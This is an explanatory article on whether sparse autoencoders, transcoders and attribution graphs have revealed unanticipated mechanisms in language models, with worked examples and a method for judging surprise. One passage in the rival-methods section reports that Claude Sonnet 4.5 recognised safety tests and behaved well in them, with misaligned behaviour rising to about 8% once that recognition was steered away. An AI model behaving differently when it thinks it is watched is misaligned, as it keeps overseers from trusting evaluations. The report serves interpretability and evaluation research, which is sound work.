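# Have sparse dictionaries revealed mechanisms in neural networks that nobody anticipated?

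## What sparse dictionaries are and why they might find the unexpected

Sparse dictionaries are a family of methods for breaking down the internal activity of a neural network. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers that people can't understand by looking at them. A sparse dictionary is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few items from a large set. Many of these items have a meaning that people can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers took up for language models in 2023. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

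Researchers don't specify in advance which items a sparse dictionary should learn. Defenders of dictionaries argue that they can therefore reveal mechanisms no researcher would have thought to test for. Whether they have done so depends on how the methods work, what people expected beforehand, and what simpler tools would have found anyway.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position, using many simple units called neurons. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

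Examining one neuron at a time, the obvious way to read such a network, mostly works poorly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and found a neuron that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

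The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. So a network can fit in more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. A feature here means anything in the network's activity that tracks a property of the input or output. Because the directions aren't exactly at right angles, when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

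Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Superposition is also probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models so sparse that superposition could not arise, but the neurons stayed polysemantic, because a language model can lower its prediction error by having one neuron represent two topics ambiguously rather than one topic cleanly.

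Recent work also suggests that individual neurons are easier to interpret than they had seemed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available dictionaries that imitate MLPs. In the later layers, over half of the dictionaries' activity came from units whose weights closely matched those of a single neuron. The neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as the dictionaries' own, though their weaker activations were less clear. Some of what a dictionary reveals may therefore have already been readable in a single neuron. Dictionaries were still clearly better at capturing very narrow features. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching dictionary unit contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the text that most strongly activated the best-matching neuron almost never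 did.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes a list of activations x and passes it through an encoder and then a decoder:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D z + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, the learned unit of the dictionary. Each column of D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. There are usually more latents than numbers in x: Bricken and colleagues expanded their 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in the run they studied most closely. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets over a great many activations (8 billion in their case) to make this quantity small:

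loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths of all the latents, multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose, so every active latent increases the total. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the K strongest latents for each input.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours stored in two dimensions. Red could have the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), which are spaced at equal angles. Any of the colours changes the first number, so that number alone is as ambiguous as a polysemantic neuron. Suppose an SAE has these three directions in both its encoder and its decoder, no offsets, and λ = 0.1. A strong red gives the activation (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, ReLU sets the negative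 values to 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0). The reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also rebuild (2, 0), but with a penalty of 0.5, so training favours the description that uses only red.

The SAE has trouble when colours overlap. Red and green at strength 1 each add up to (0.5, 0.87). The SAE picks the right pair but gives each colour half its strength, so it returns (0.25, 0.43), with a squared error of 0.25 and a loss of 0.35. When all three colours are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none are.

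This training requires no labels. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who developed the method for language models in parallel, needed only unlabelled activations in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. To find out what a latent means after training, a researcher collects the texts on which it is strongest and looks for what they share, or has a language model do this and then checks the description against other texts. The dictionary doesn't name its latents, so each name also reflects the expectations of the person or model that chose it.

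The units also aren't guaranteed to be the ones the network uses. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, so a claim that the units recover the network's true structure needs separate evidence.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a state of the network. To describe a computation, researchers use a transcoder, a variant that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to explore at length. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it receives what goes into an MLP and learns to predict what comes out:

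loss = ‖MLP(x) − (D z + c)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Transcoder units are about as readable as SAE units. In a blind reading of 50 of each, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder units and 38 SAE units.

What it buys is easiest to see from an example of theirs. Suppose an SAE latent after an MLP fires, and an experiment on one sentence shows that a latent for Polish surnames before the MLP made it fire. Would English surnames have done as well? Are there sentences where the surname latent fires and the later one stays silent? One sentence cannot settle this, because the route runs through a great many neurons whose behaviour changes with the input. Between two transcoder features, as researchers here call the latents, the direct contribution of the earlier to the later is a plain product:

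contribution = z × (d · e)

Here z is the earlier feature's activation, d is its decoder direction and e is the later feature's encoder direction. Only z varies with the input, because the part in brackets depends only on the weights.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this at Anthropic to a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the predicted output at layer ℓ is a sum over every layer so far:

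ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) z(1) + D(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

The loss is the sum of all the layers' squared errors plus a sparsity penalty. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which on its own is a rough copy of the original. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, from which the researchers had excluded the easy ones.

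To study a single prompt, they correct the copy by adding back the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's outputs on that prompt, and its features affect one another linearly. An attribution graph shows those effects. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which represent the transcoder's mistakes and have no incoming edges or interpretation. The value of each edge from a feature is that feature's activation times the weight of its connection to the later feature, and the values of the edges into a feature add up to its input. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph includes the information that moved between tokens but doesn't explain why the model moved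 it.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes remain, which people then sort into groups called supernodes. For example, one prompt required an acronym of a name that included "Digital". Three features responded to that word in different cases and contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered. They tried several automatic ways of grouping and found none sufficient, so the diagrams in published papers depend a good deal on human choices.

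Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the technique to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, Dallas features led to Texas features, which led to "Austin" together with features that promote naming a capital. The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

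The graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the right answer by a different route from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used the graph to form hypotheses and tested them in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

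Such an edit should keep the dictionary's own errors out of the result. For an SAE, Lamsiyah and colleagues give the rule h′ = h + D(z′ − z), which adds only the decoded change to the original activation h and leaves unchanged whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Some successful tests are stronger evidence than others. Lindsey and colleagues hold part of the network fixed while they edit, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from these successes.

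### The rival methods

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activations from examples with and without some property, such as harmful intent in a user's request. It takes little compute to train and is often very accurate, but the researcher has to think of the property first and find labelled examples.

Difference-in-means steering starts from similar material. The researcher averages the activations over texts that show a property and subtracts the average over texts that lack it. While the model runs, the researcher adds the resulting direction to its activations or subtracts it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a case where a single contrasting pair of prompts was enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction derived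 from that pair, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

In activation patching, the researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another, say from a prompt about Oakland into one about Dallas, and checks whether the answer changes. This shows where in the network the difference between the two prompts matters, if the researcher has chosen an informative pair. The results can be misleading, however. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which patching changed the answer through a route that the model did not normally use.

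Prompting means telling the language model under study to behave in some way, asking it about its behaviour, or giving another model a set of texts and asking what distinguishes them. Data search means examining training data or outputs directly, with keyword counts, topic models or plain reading. Both methods can start without a named concept, so they are alternatives to dictionaries for discovering new concepts as well as detecting known ones.

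### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Dictionaries have tended to perform worse than simpler methods when researchers name the concept in advance, and by 2025 such results had cooled much of the early enthusiasm. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests used dictionaries for the wrong task. The concept is an input in tasks like "Does this text mention dogs?" and "make the output less sycophantic", but it is the output when the question is "What predicts whether people engage with a headline?" They argue that dictionaries are strong on questions like the last one, even if they are weaker when the concept is given.

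There are reasons to expect sparse dictionaries to be more useful for suggesting new concepts than for detecting known ones or steering with them. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier that uses the activation directly has an advantage. Steering has to compete with prompting, and developers have trained their models to follow instructions. Suggesting concepts is a different task, because the possible concepts are endless and a dictionary narrows them to a set that is rich enough to be useful and short enough to search. Mistakes also matter less, because once the search has produced a concept, a researcher can label the data for it directly and discard the dictionary. For example, a latent can suggest the right concept even if it misses too many of the relevant headlines to be a good detector.

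Their best comparative evidence is a study by Movva and colleagues. Movva, who is also joint first author of the position paper, and colleagues trained an SAE on representations of texts such as news headlines, selected the latents that predicted an outcome such as engagement, and turned them into plain-language hypotheses. More of these hypotheses reached statistical significance than those from topic models, word sequences or prompting, and human raters found them more helpful. Their other main evidence is Lindsey and colleagues' work on Haiku.

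Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown when the researcher cannot specify which concept answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher can understand surprise well and still not know that it predicts clicks on headlines. This standard is much easier to meet than that of a mechanism nobody anticipated. It covers any answer the searcher could not have written down beforehand, even if a colleague could have, or if it was among the first things anyone would have tried. Peng and colleagues do remark that the routes Lindsey and colleagues found are difficult to forecast, but their distinction between known and unknown concepts does not depend on this.

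Peng and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the most important problems, including steering, start from a known concept, so success elsewhere doesn't justify investing more in dictionaries. They reply with a list of open questions in auditing, medicine and the social sciences where the concept is unknown. The second is that the division between known and unknown concepts is too neat, since SAEs may yet do well on known ones. They grant this and cite some encouraging results. Neither reply addresses the possibility that prompting or data search could discover unknown concepts just as well. Most of the evidence on that point comes from the comparison in the headline study.

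Lindsey and colleagues make a more general argument for working from the bottom up. Networks learn with little supervision and may develop mechanisms that nobody anticipates, so it makes sense to look at them with a tool that assumes as little as possible. They accept that once someone has a hypothesis, a simpler tool such as a linear probe may be able to test it. The difficult step, they expect, will often be arriving at the hypothesis, and more so as models become more capable. Guessing the broad outline is not enough either, because a complete, testable hypothesis needs the details. (They set aside details that a computer could find by trying every option, such as the layer where something happens.)

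The work of testing also grows with the number of guesses. If the right mechanism is the twentieth guess, and every guess needs its own dataset and probe, the researcher has to build twenty of each. With attribution graphs, the large effort is training the transcoder at the start. After that, when the method works, a practised reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though checking it can take longer. Lindsey and colleagues write that "our subjective answer is yes" to the question of whether they found mechanisms they would not have guessed, but add that they did not preregister their hypotheses or run a blinded comparison.

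Even sceptics of SAEs still see them as useful for discovery. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced in March 2025 that they were giving SAE research a lower priority, but they still expected SAEs to help in exploring mysterious failures. By December, Google DeepMind was advising researchers to start every problem with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and to add complexity only when those had failed. The team still called SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but held that researchers who have a clear thing to study do better to build a dataset for it. The remaining dispute is over how often researchers lack a clear thing to study, and whether a dictionary is then their best source of ideas.

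Work by Smith and colleagues shows how hard this is to settle. They were training probes to detect harmful requests, and with SAEs they quickly noticed that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also used SAEs to find spurious correlations of this sort, then got similar results from simple methods without SAEs. Smith and colleagues thought it plausible that, given more time, they would have found theirs without SAEs too.

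## How to judge whether a finding was unanticipated

Nobody else can directly check Lindsey and colleagues' claim that they found mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed. Because they "did not formally preregister hypotheses", there is no dated record of what they expected, and without a blinded comparison nobody knows whether people who hadn't seen the graphs could have guessed the mechanisms. This is the main gap in the evidence on whether dictionaries reveal the unexpected, because those who argue that they do rely so heavily on this work on Haiku. The claim may still be right, but anyone who wants to test it has to use earlier papers, the researchers' remarks about their own expectations, and the results of other methods to reconstruct what people expected.

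Judging whether a finding was unanticipated takes five steps: stating exactly what the researchers found, looking for anyone who expected it, checking whether the idea came from the dictionary, asking whether it could have come from another method, and seeing how the finding fared in later tests.

### Behaviour, algorithm and detail

Most reported findings mix claims about a model's behaviour, the main steps that produce it, and the details of those steps. For the Dallas prompt, the behaviour is that Haiku answers "Austin". The main steps are getting from the city to the state and from the state to the capital. The details include the direct path from Dallas to Austin and an odd feature in the late layers that lowers the probability of "Austin" just when the model is likely to produce it.

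The level of description matters because an observer can be unsurprised at one level and astonished at another. Details need the most care, since a long enough description almost always contains something that nobody predicted. Suppose a mechanism has ten independent details, and an expert has an 80% chance of guessing each one. The chance of guessing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so most experts would get the full description wrong even though no single part would surprise them. Lindsey and colleagues are right that a testable hypothesis needs details, and these do make it harder to guess. But a detail is surprising only if someone who already knew the outline would have expected otherwise.

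### Who expected it

Earlier papers are the best evidence of what people expected, because they have dates on them. Lindsey and colleagues list many in their review of related work. Several groups had already found that language models can recall facts in two steps but don't always do so. The route through Texas was therefore no surprise, and the shortcut beside it also fits the earlier results. Their finding that Haiku processes different languages partly through shared features was no surprise either. Earlier researchers had found language-specific processing at the beginning and end of a network, with shared processing in between. They had used activation patching and the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's intermediate activations into word predictions.

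But researchers have hunches they never publish, and they seldom write up a mechanism that seems too obvious to test. So it helps when they say what they had expected, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they wrote that they had expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes. Such a statement is more useful than a general report of surprise because it names the rival hypothesis. Still, they published it after they knew the result, and people sometimes misremember what they used to think.

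### Hindsight bias and forecasts

People tend to see an outcome as more probable once they know it happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In the classic experiment, Fischhoff (1975) asked one group to read about a historical or clinical event and estimate the likelihood of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and each group was told a different one. Three of the four were therefore told a false outcome, but people still tended to rate the outcome they had been given as more likely than the first group did.

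Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) examined a dispute much like the one about dictionaries, in which an observer claims that a study was unnecessary because its results were predictable. They described experiments to two groups, telling one the results and asking the other to consider them only as possibilities. As Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) recount in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, the people who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate. Having to explain how the opposite result could have happened reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

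Chen and colleagues repeated this experiment with 608 people in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021). According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a database of replications, the average effect was 0.40 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who knew the result would judge it more predictable about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing the result made no difference.

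Hindsight bias makes known results look obvious, so if anything it would have made Lindsey and colleagues feel less surprised by their findings. It is more likely to mislead sceptics who read about a mechanism found with a dictionary and feel sure that they would have guessed it. Lindsey and colleagues' report of surprise has different weaknesses, because they chose which findings to present, and surprising ones make a better case for a new method.

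Although well known, the bias also doesn't appear consistently in studies. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the database's entry for the 1975 experiment, lists one successful replication and two failures. Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias in experiments with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, though they suspect they had weakened it by asking people to explain alternative outcomes straight away. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports a 2026 study in which Blank and colleagues surveyed 351 researchers presenting conference posters. Preregistration was unrelated to how expected the researchers later found their results (r = −0.01).

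Nobody can correct Lindsey and colleagues' answer by subtracting a standard amount for bias, or assume that preregistration alone would have changed how they felt. But a record made beforehand does provide something to compare the result with. Asking people afterwards is a poor substitute, partly because a higher estimate after the event is sometimes correct. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. If that ball is blue, it is reasonable to raise the estimate above 50%. Someone who says afterwards that blue was always fairly likely may have learned something or may be fooling themselves, and we can't tell which without a forecast made before the draw.

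For a study that uses sparse dictionaries, the natural forecasters would be interpretability researchers who know what the model does but haven't seen its attribution graph. They would first have to describe the likely mechanism in their own words, because a list of options would suggest mechanisms they might not have thought of. They could then assign a probability to each mechanism on a list that includes the real one and plausible false ones.

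### Measuring surprise

Forecasts make it possible to put a number on surprise. Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the posterior, what someone believes after seeing the evidence, from the prior, what they believed before. For a claim that is either true or false, with probability p beforehand and q afterwards, the surprise in bits is:

surprise = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose a researcher gives a proposed mechanism a 10% chance, and experiments raise this to 90%. The surprise is 0.9 × log₂(9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/9), which is 2.85 − 0.32, or about 2.5 bits. For a colleague who goes from 60% to 90%, the surprise is 0.9 × log₂(1.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.25), which is 0.53 − 0.20, or about 0.3 bits. The result was nearly eight times as surprising for the first researcher. If the evidence doesn't change the probability someone gives the mechanism, the surprise is zero.

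In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) present an automated research system built around this measure. The system starts with a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes hypotheses about the data, then writes and runs code to test them. The system focuses its search on areas where earlier results have shifted the model's stated beliefs.

Agarwal and colleagues measure a model's belief in a hypothesis by repeatedly asking it whether the hypothesis is true and counting the yes answers. With GPT-4o, they ask 30 times without the test results and 30 times with them. They represent each belief as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each probability is. Its average is (1 + yes answers without the results) / 32 at first, and (1 + yes answers from both rounds) / 62 afterwards, so the two sets of answers count equally. If the model says yes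 3 times without the results and 28 times with them, the average rises from 0.125 to only about 0.52.

They combine the answers like this because GPT-4o's prior belief changed too easily. Its belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan started at 0.96 but fell to 0.51 when they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, about where it would be with no prior view. They also count a result as a surprise only when the average reaches or crosses 0.5, so the move from 0.125 to 0.52 just qualifies, but a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 does not.

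Agarwal and colleagues then checked whether people agreed with the system. Three people with a master's or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject rated each hypothesis, and 67% of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had found through Bayesian surprise also surprised the raters (95% confidence interval 63–71%). Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but they recruited them online and did not require a background in the dataset's field. The raters' familiarity with the field made little difference to the result, however. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that Bayesian surprise, as measured in a language model, is only a proxy for novelty to humans.

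When the system instead pursued hypotheses that GPT-4o directly labeled surprising, only 11% of them surprised people. The figure was 15% for hypotheses labeled interesting and 21% for those labeled useful. Human researchers may well be better judges of their own surprise than GPT-4o, but these results are still a reason to ask people for their beliefs before and after a result, and not just whether they found it surprising.

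### Whose beliefs count

If a specialist starts with a probability of 0.6 and a newcomer with 0.1, the same discovery shifts the specialist's beliefs by 0.3 bits and the newcomer's by 2.5. Whether a finding was unanticipated therefore depends on whose beliefs are used. The claim about dictionaries concerns mechanisms that no researcher would have thought to test, so the relevant group is people who study how networks work, including those who don't use dictionaries. Their beliefs should be judged as of just before the finding came out, assuming they had access to the published literature.

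Taking the earlier literature into account can substantially change which findings count as unanticipated. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) noticed that AutoDiscovery judged each result against prior beliefs that didn't take its own earlier discoveries into account. They showed the model up to 25 of the most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief, and counted a result as a surprise if it moved that belief by at least 0.3. The average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses fell from 85 to 53. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but some new ones appeared because the earlier findings had shifted the model's prior belief in the wrong direction.

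Human experts found the same problem, but less often. They judged that earlier findings already gave useful evidence about 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising, and about 8 of the 32 in social science. Similarly, if researchers use a dictionary to find a mechanism in one model and then find a closely related one in another, they shouldn't count both as surprises.

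Experts will still disagree, so it is best to report the range of their forecasts. Taking "nobody" literally would also be too strict, since someone has probably guessed almost anything. A mechanism was anticipated if a paper presented it as likely or someone designed an experiment to look for it, but a stray guess among twenty others hardly counts.

### Where the idea came from

An unexpected finding is evidence for dictionaries only if researchers got the idea from the dictionary. Researchers often start with a concept, label some texts for it and pick the latent that best matches the labels. Wu and colleagues did this in steering tests that Peng and colleagues discuss. They started with a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, picked the latent that best predicted it and strengthened that latent while the model wrote. They might have learned a good deal about the latent, but they could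 not have discovered the concept this way because they had chosen it beforehand.

A finding from labeled data can still be unanticipated if the labels record only the outcome that researchers want to explain, rather than the idea itself. In Movva and colleagues' study of headlines, the labels recorded only engagement, and the concepts came from the dictionary.

The choice of prompt can also reflect what researchers expect to find. Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas example to test whether Haiku reasons in two steps or had memorised the answer. They already knew what an intermediate step would look like, so the Texas features matched a step they had anticipated. A latent is better evidence of discovery when it fits none of the explanations the researchers were considering and they have to think of a new one.

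### What another method could have proposed

It is almost impossible to prove that researchers could have found a given mechanism only by using a dictionary. The claim covers every other method, including ones nobody has invented, used by any researcher with unlimited time. No number of failed attempts can prove it, though a single success with another method would disprove it. Once the finding is public, few people can search for the mechanism without already knowing the answer. Using a language model for the search may not avoid this problem, since its training data may include the paper.

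Finding the same thing later with a probe does not by itself show that the dictionary was unnecessary. If the probe's concept and labelled examples both come from the dictionary paper, the probe confirms the finding but would not have led anyone to it. To show that the dictionary was unnecessary, someone has to reach the idea using only what researchers knew before the paper.

A weaker, testable claim is that dictionaries help people propose the right mechanism more often or sooner. To test it, researchers could give two groups the same model, puzzling behaviour, time and computing power, and let only one group use a dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that they ultimately care about how long researchers take to identify the correct hypothesis.

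In tests of AutoDiscovery, Agarwal and colleagues gave several search strategies the same language model and a budget of 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets. Their own strategy found 5–29% more surprises than the others. But when they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at greater length, their strategy no longer beat a simple one that always pursued the most promising line. A comparison like this therefore shows an advantage only for a particular budget and model, and a better model may do as well with a simpler strategy.

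A small comparison is also weak evidence that a mechanism was unanticipated. Suppose ten teams without a dictionary all fail to propose it. Even if each team had a 26% chance of success, all ten would fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten failures can't rule out a success rate of one in four.

### Later tests and the verdict

An unexpected mechanism also needs stronger evidence than an expected one. To raise the probability of a claim from 0.6 to 0.9, the evidence has to be 6 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. To raise it from 0.1 to 0.9, that ratio has to be 81. People seem to have some sense of this. For seven of the eight results in Munnich and colleagues' two experiments, participants who found the result more surprising also thought it less likely to replicate. The most convincing tests of a dictionary finding change the original model's output, use prompts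 that weren't used in the discovery, and come from other groups with other dictionaries.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What people expected | Source of the idea | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine surprise | Nobody on record expected the main mechanism | The dictionary | Support it |
| Surprising detail | The general outline, but not this part | The dictionary | Support it |
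| Confirmation | Researchers had proposed it or set out to look for it | Earlier work or the researchers' own hypothesis | Support it |
| Unsettled | The evidence is missing or unclear on at least one of these points | Unclear in some cases | Missing or conflicting in some cases |

If later tests refute a mechanism, it isn't a finding and doesn't need to be classified. If researchers came across an unexpected mechanism by other means and then looked for it with a dictionary, the dictionary only confirmed it, however surprising it was. Whether another method could have suggested the mechanism doesn't change how the finding is classified, but it does affect how much credit the dictionary deserves. If a few hours of reading the model's outputs would have suggested the mechanism, it is a weak argument for training a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute, even if the mechanism surprised everyone.

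On these criteria, the two-step route from Dallas to Austin is a confirmation. The feature that discourages "Austin" is an unsettled case. Lindsey and colleagues often saw such features in the late layers, where they make the word the model is about to produce less likely. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't certain what the features do or why they are so common. Other researchers had already reported related results for individual neurons, so even if the suspicion is right, researchers may not have needed a dictionary to reach it.

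## Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise the rhymes in its couplets, but they found that it plans them. A model that produces one token at a time could improvise by writing a line that makes sense and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. It could also plan, by choosing a rhyming word before it starts the line and writing towards that word. The researchers had expected features for the right sound and features for the right topic to combine at the end of the line to favour one word.

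### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The main example begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" contains an important group of features on the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features on the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then strengthened the features that made Haiku output "rabbit" at the end of the line.

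Lindsey and colleagues then tested this in Haiku itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature they had found in another poem, trying this at one token position at a time. It affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

The researchers also checked whether the candidates influence the words in between, because a model could pick its last word early without using it to choose the earlier words. In a graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. When they had it rewrite the whole line, it changed the sentence structure to fit the new ending.

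To test this beyond one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", adding "green" produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." In one published example, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

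These injections show that a word added at the line break can control the line, even when that breaks the rhyme. They are weaker evidence that Haiku normally picks its word there. The best evidence for that is the suppression of "rabbit" and "habit", which Lindsey and colleagues report in detail for one couplet. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed them in the other half, or Haiku may not always plan.

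### Earlier evidence of look-ahead

Lindsey and colleagues present the couplet as adding to existing evidence of planning in language models and game-playing networks. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes several of the language-model studies. In 2023, Pal and colleagues used a model's current activations to decode tokens it had yet to write, though they didn't call this planning. Dong and colleagues trained probes on models' activations for story-writing prompts, and the probes could predict properties of the text to come. In a paper that came out after the Haiku study, Pochinkov decoded a paragraph's topic from a model's activations just before the model began writing it, but Pochinkov and colleagues had already reported planning representations in 2024.

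Unfaithful explanations were another hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. The answer must have influenced the reasoning before the model stated the answer.

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues reported evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead, as Ma and Rui (2026) recount in *Where's the Plan?* Looking ahead helps to win at chess, so it is less surprising there than in a model trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. Similarly, Jacopin (2026) writes in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that earlier researchers had located planning machinery in networks trained to plan, such as one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, while Lindsey and colleagues were the first to locate it in an ordinary pretrained language model.

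There were also reasons to expect improvisation. Several groups had shown that language models were poor at making explicit plans. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system that takes the same time over every token can't reason in a principled way on its own. This argument applies less to rhyming, which needs only a little planning.

The earlier probing results were also weaker evidence of planning than they seemed. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict the future tokens of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although this task requires no planning. They repeated the story experiment with prompts that asked for a new animal character. In Llama-3-8B, probes predicted the animal fairly well before the model had written anything. They then replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal.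 In every model they tested, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases.

They therefore propose a stricter definition with two conditions. A model plans forward if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word. It plans backward if the same representation also makes it choose earlier words that prepare for the later one. Suppose a model activates "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas". If this causes it to say "Austin" two tokens later, it has planned forward. But it would have written "is" anyway, so it hasn't planned backward. By this standard, the work on Haiku went well beyond the earlier studies, because Lindsey and colleagues changed the planned word and saw the rest of the line change with it.

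### Finding the rhyme without a dictionary

Only Anthropic has access to Haiku's internals, so other researchers have had to test the idea on models with public weights. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used difference-in-means steering, with 85 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, they took the difference between the two families' average activations and added 1.5 times that difference to the activations of a single token.

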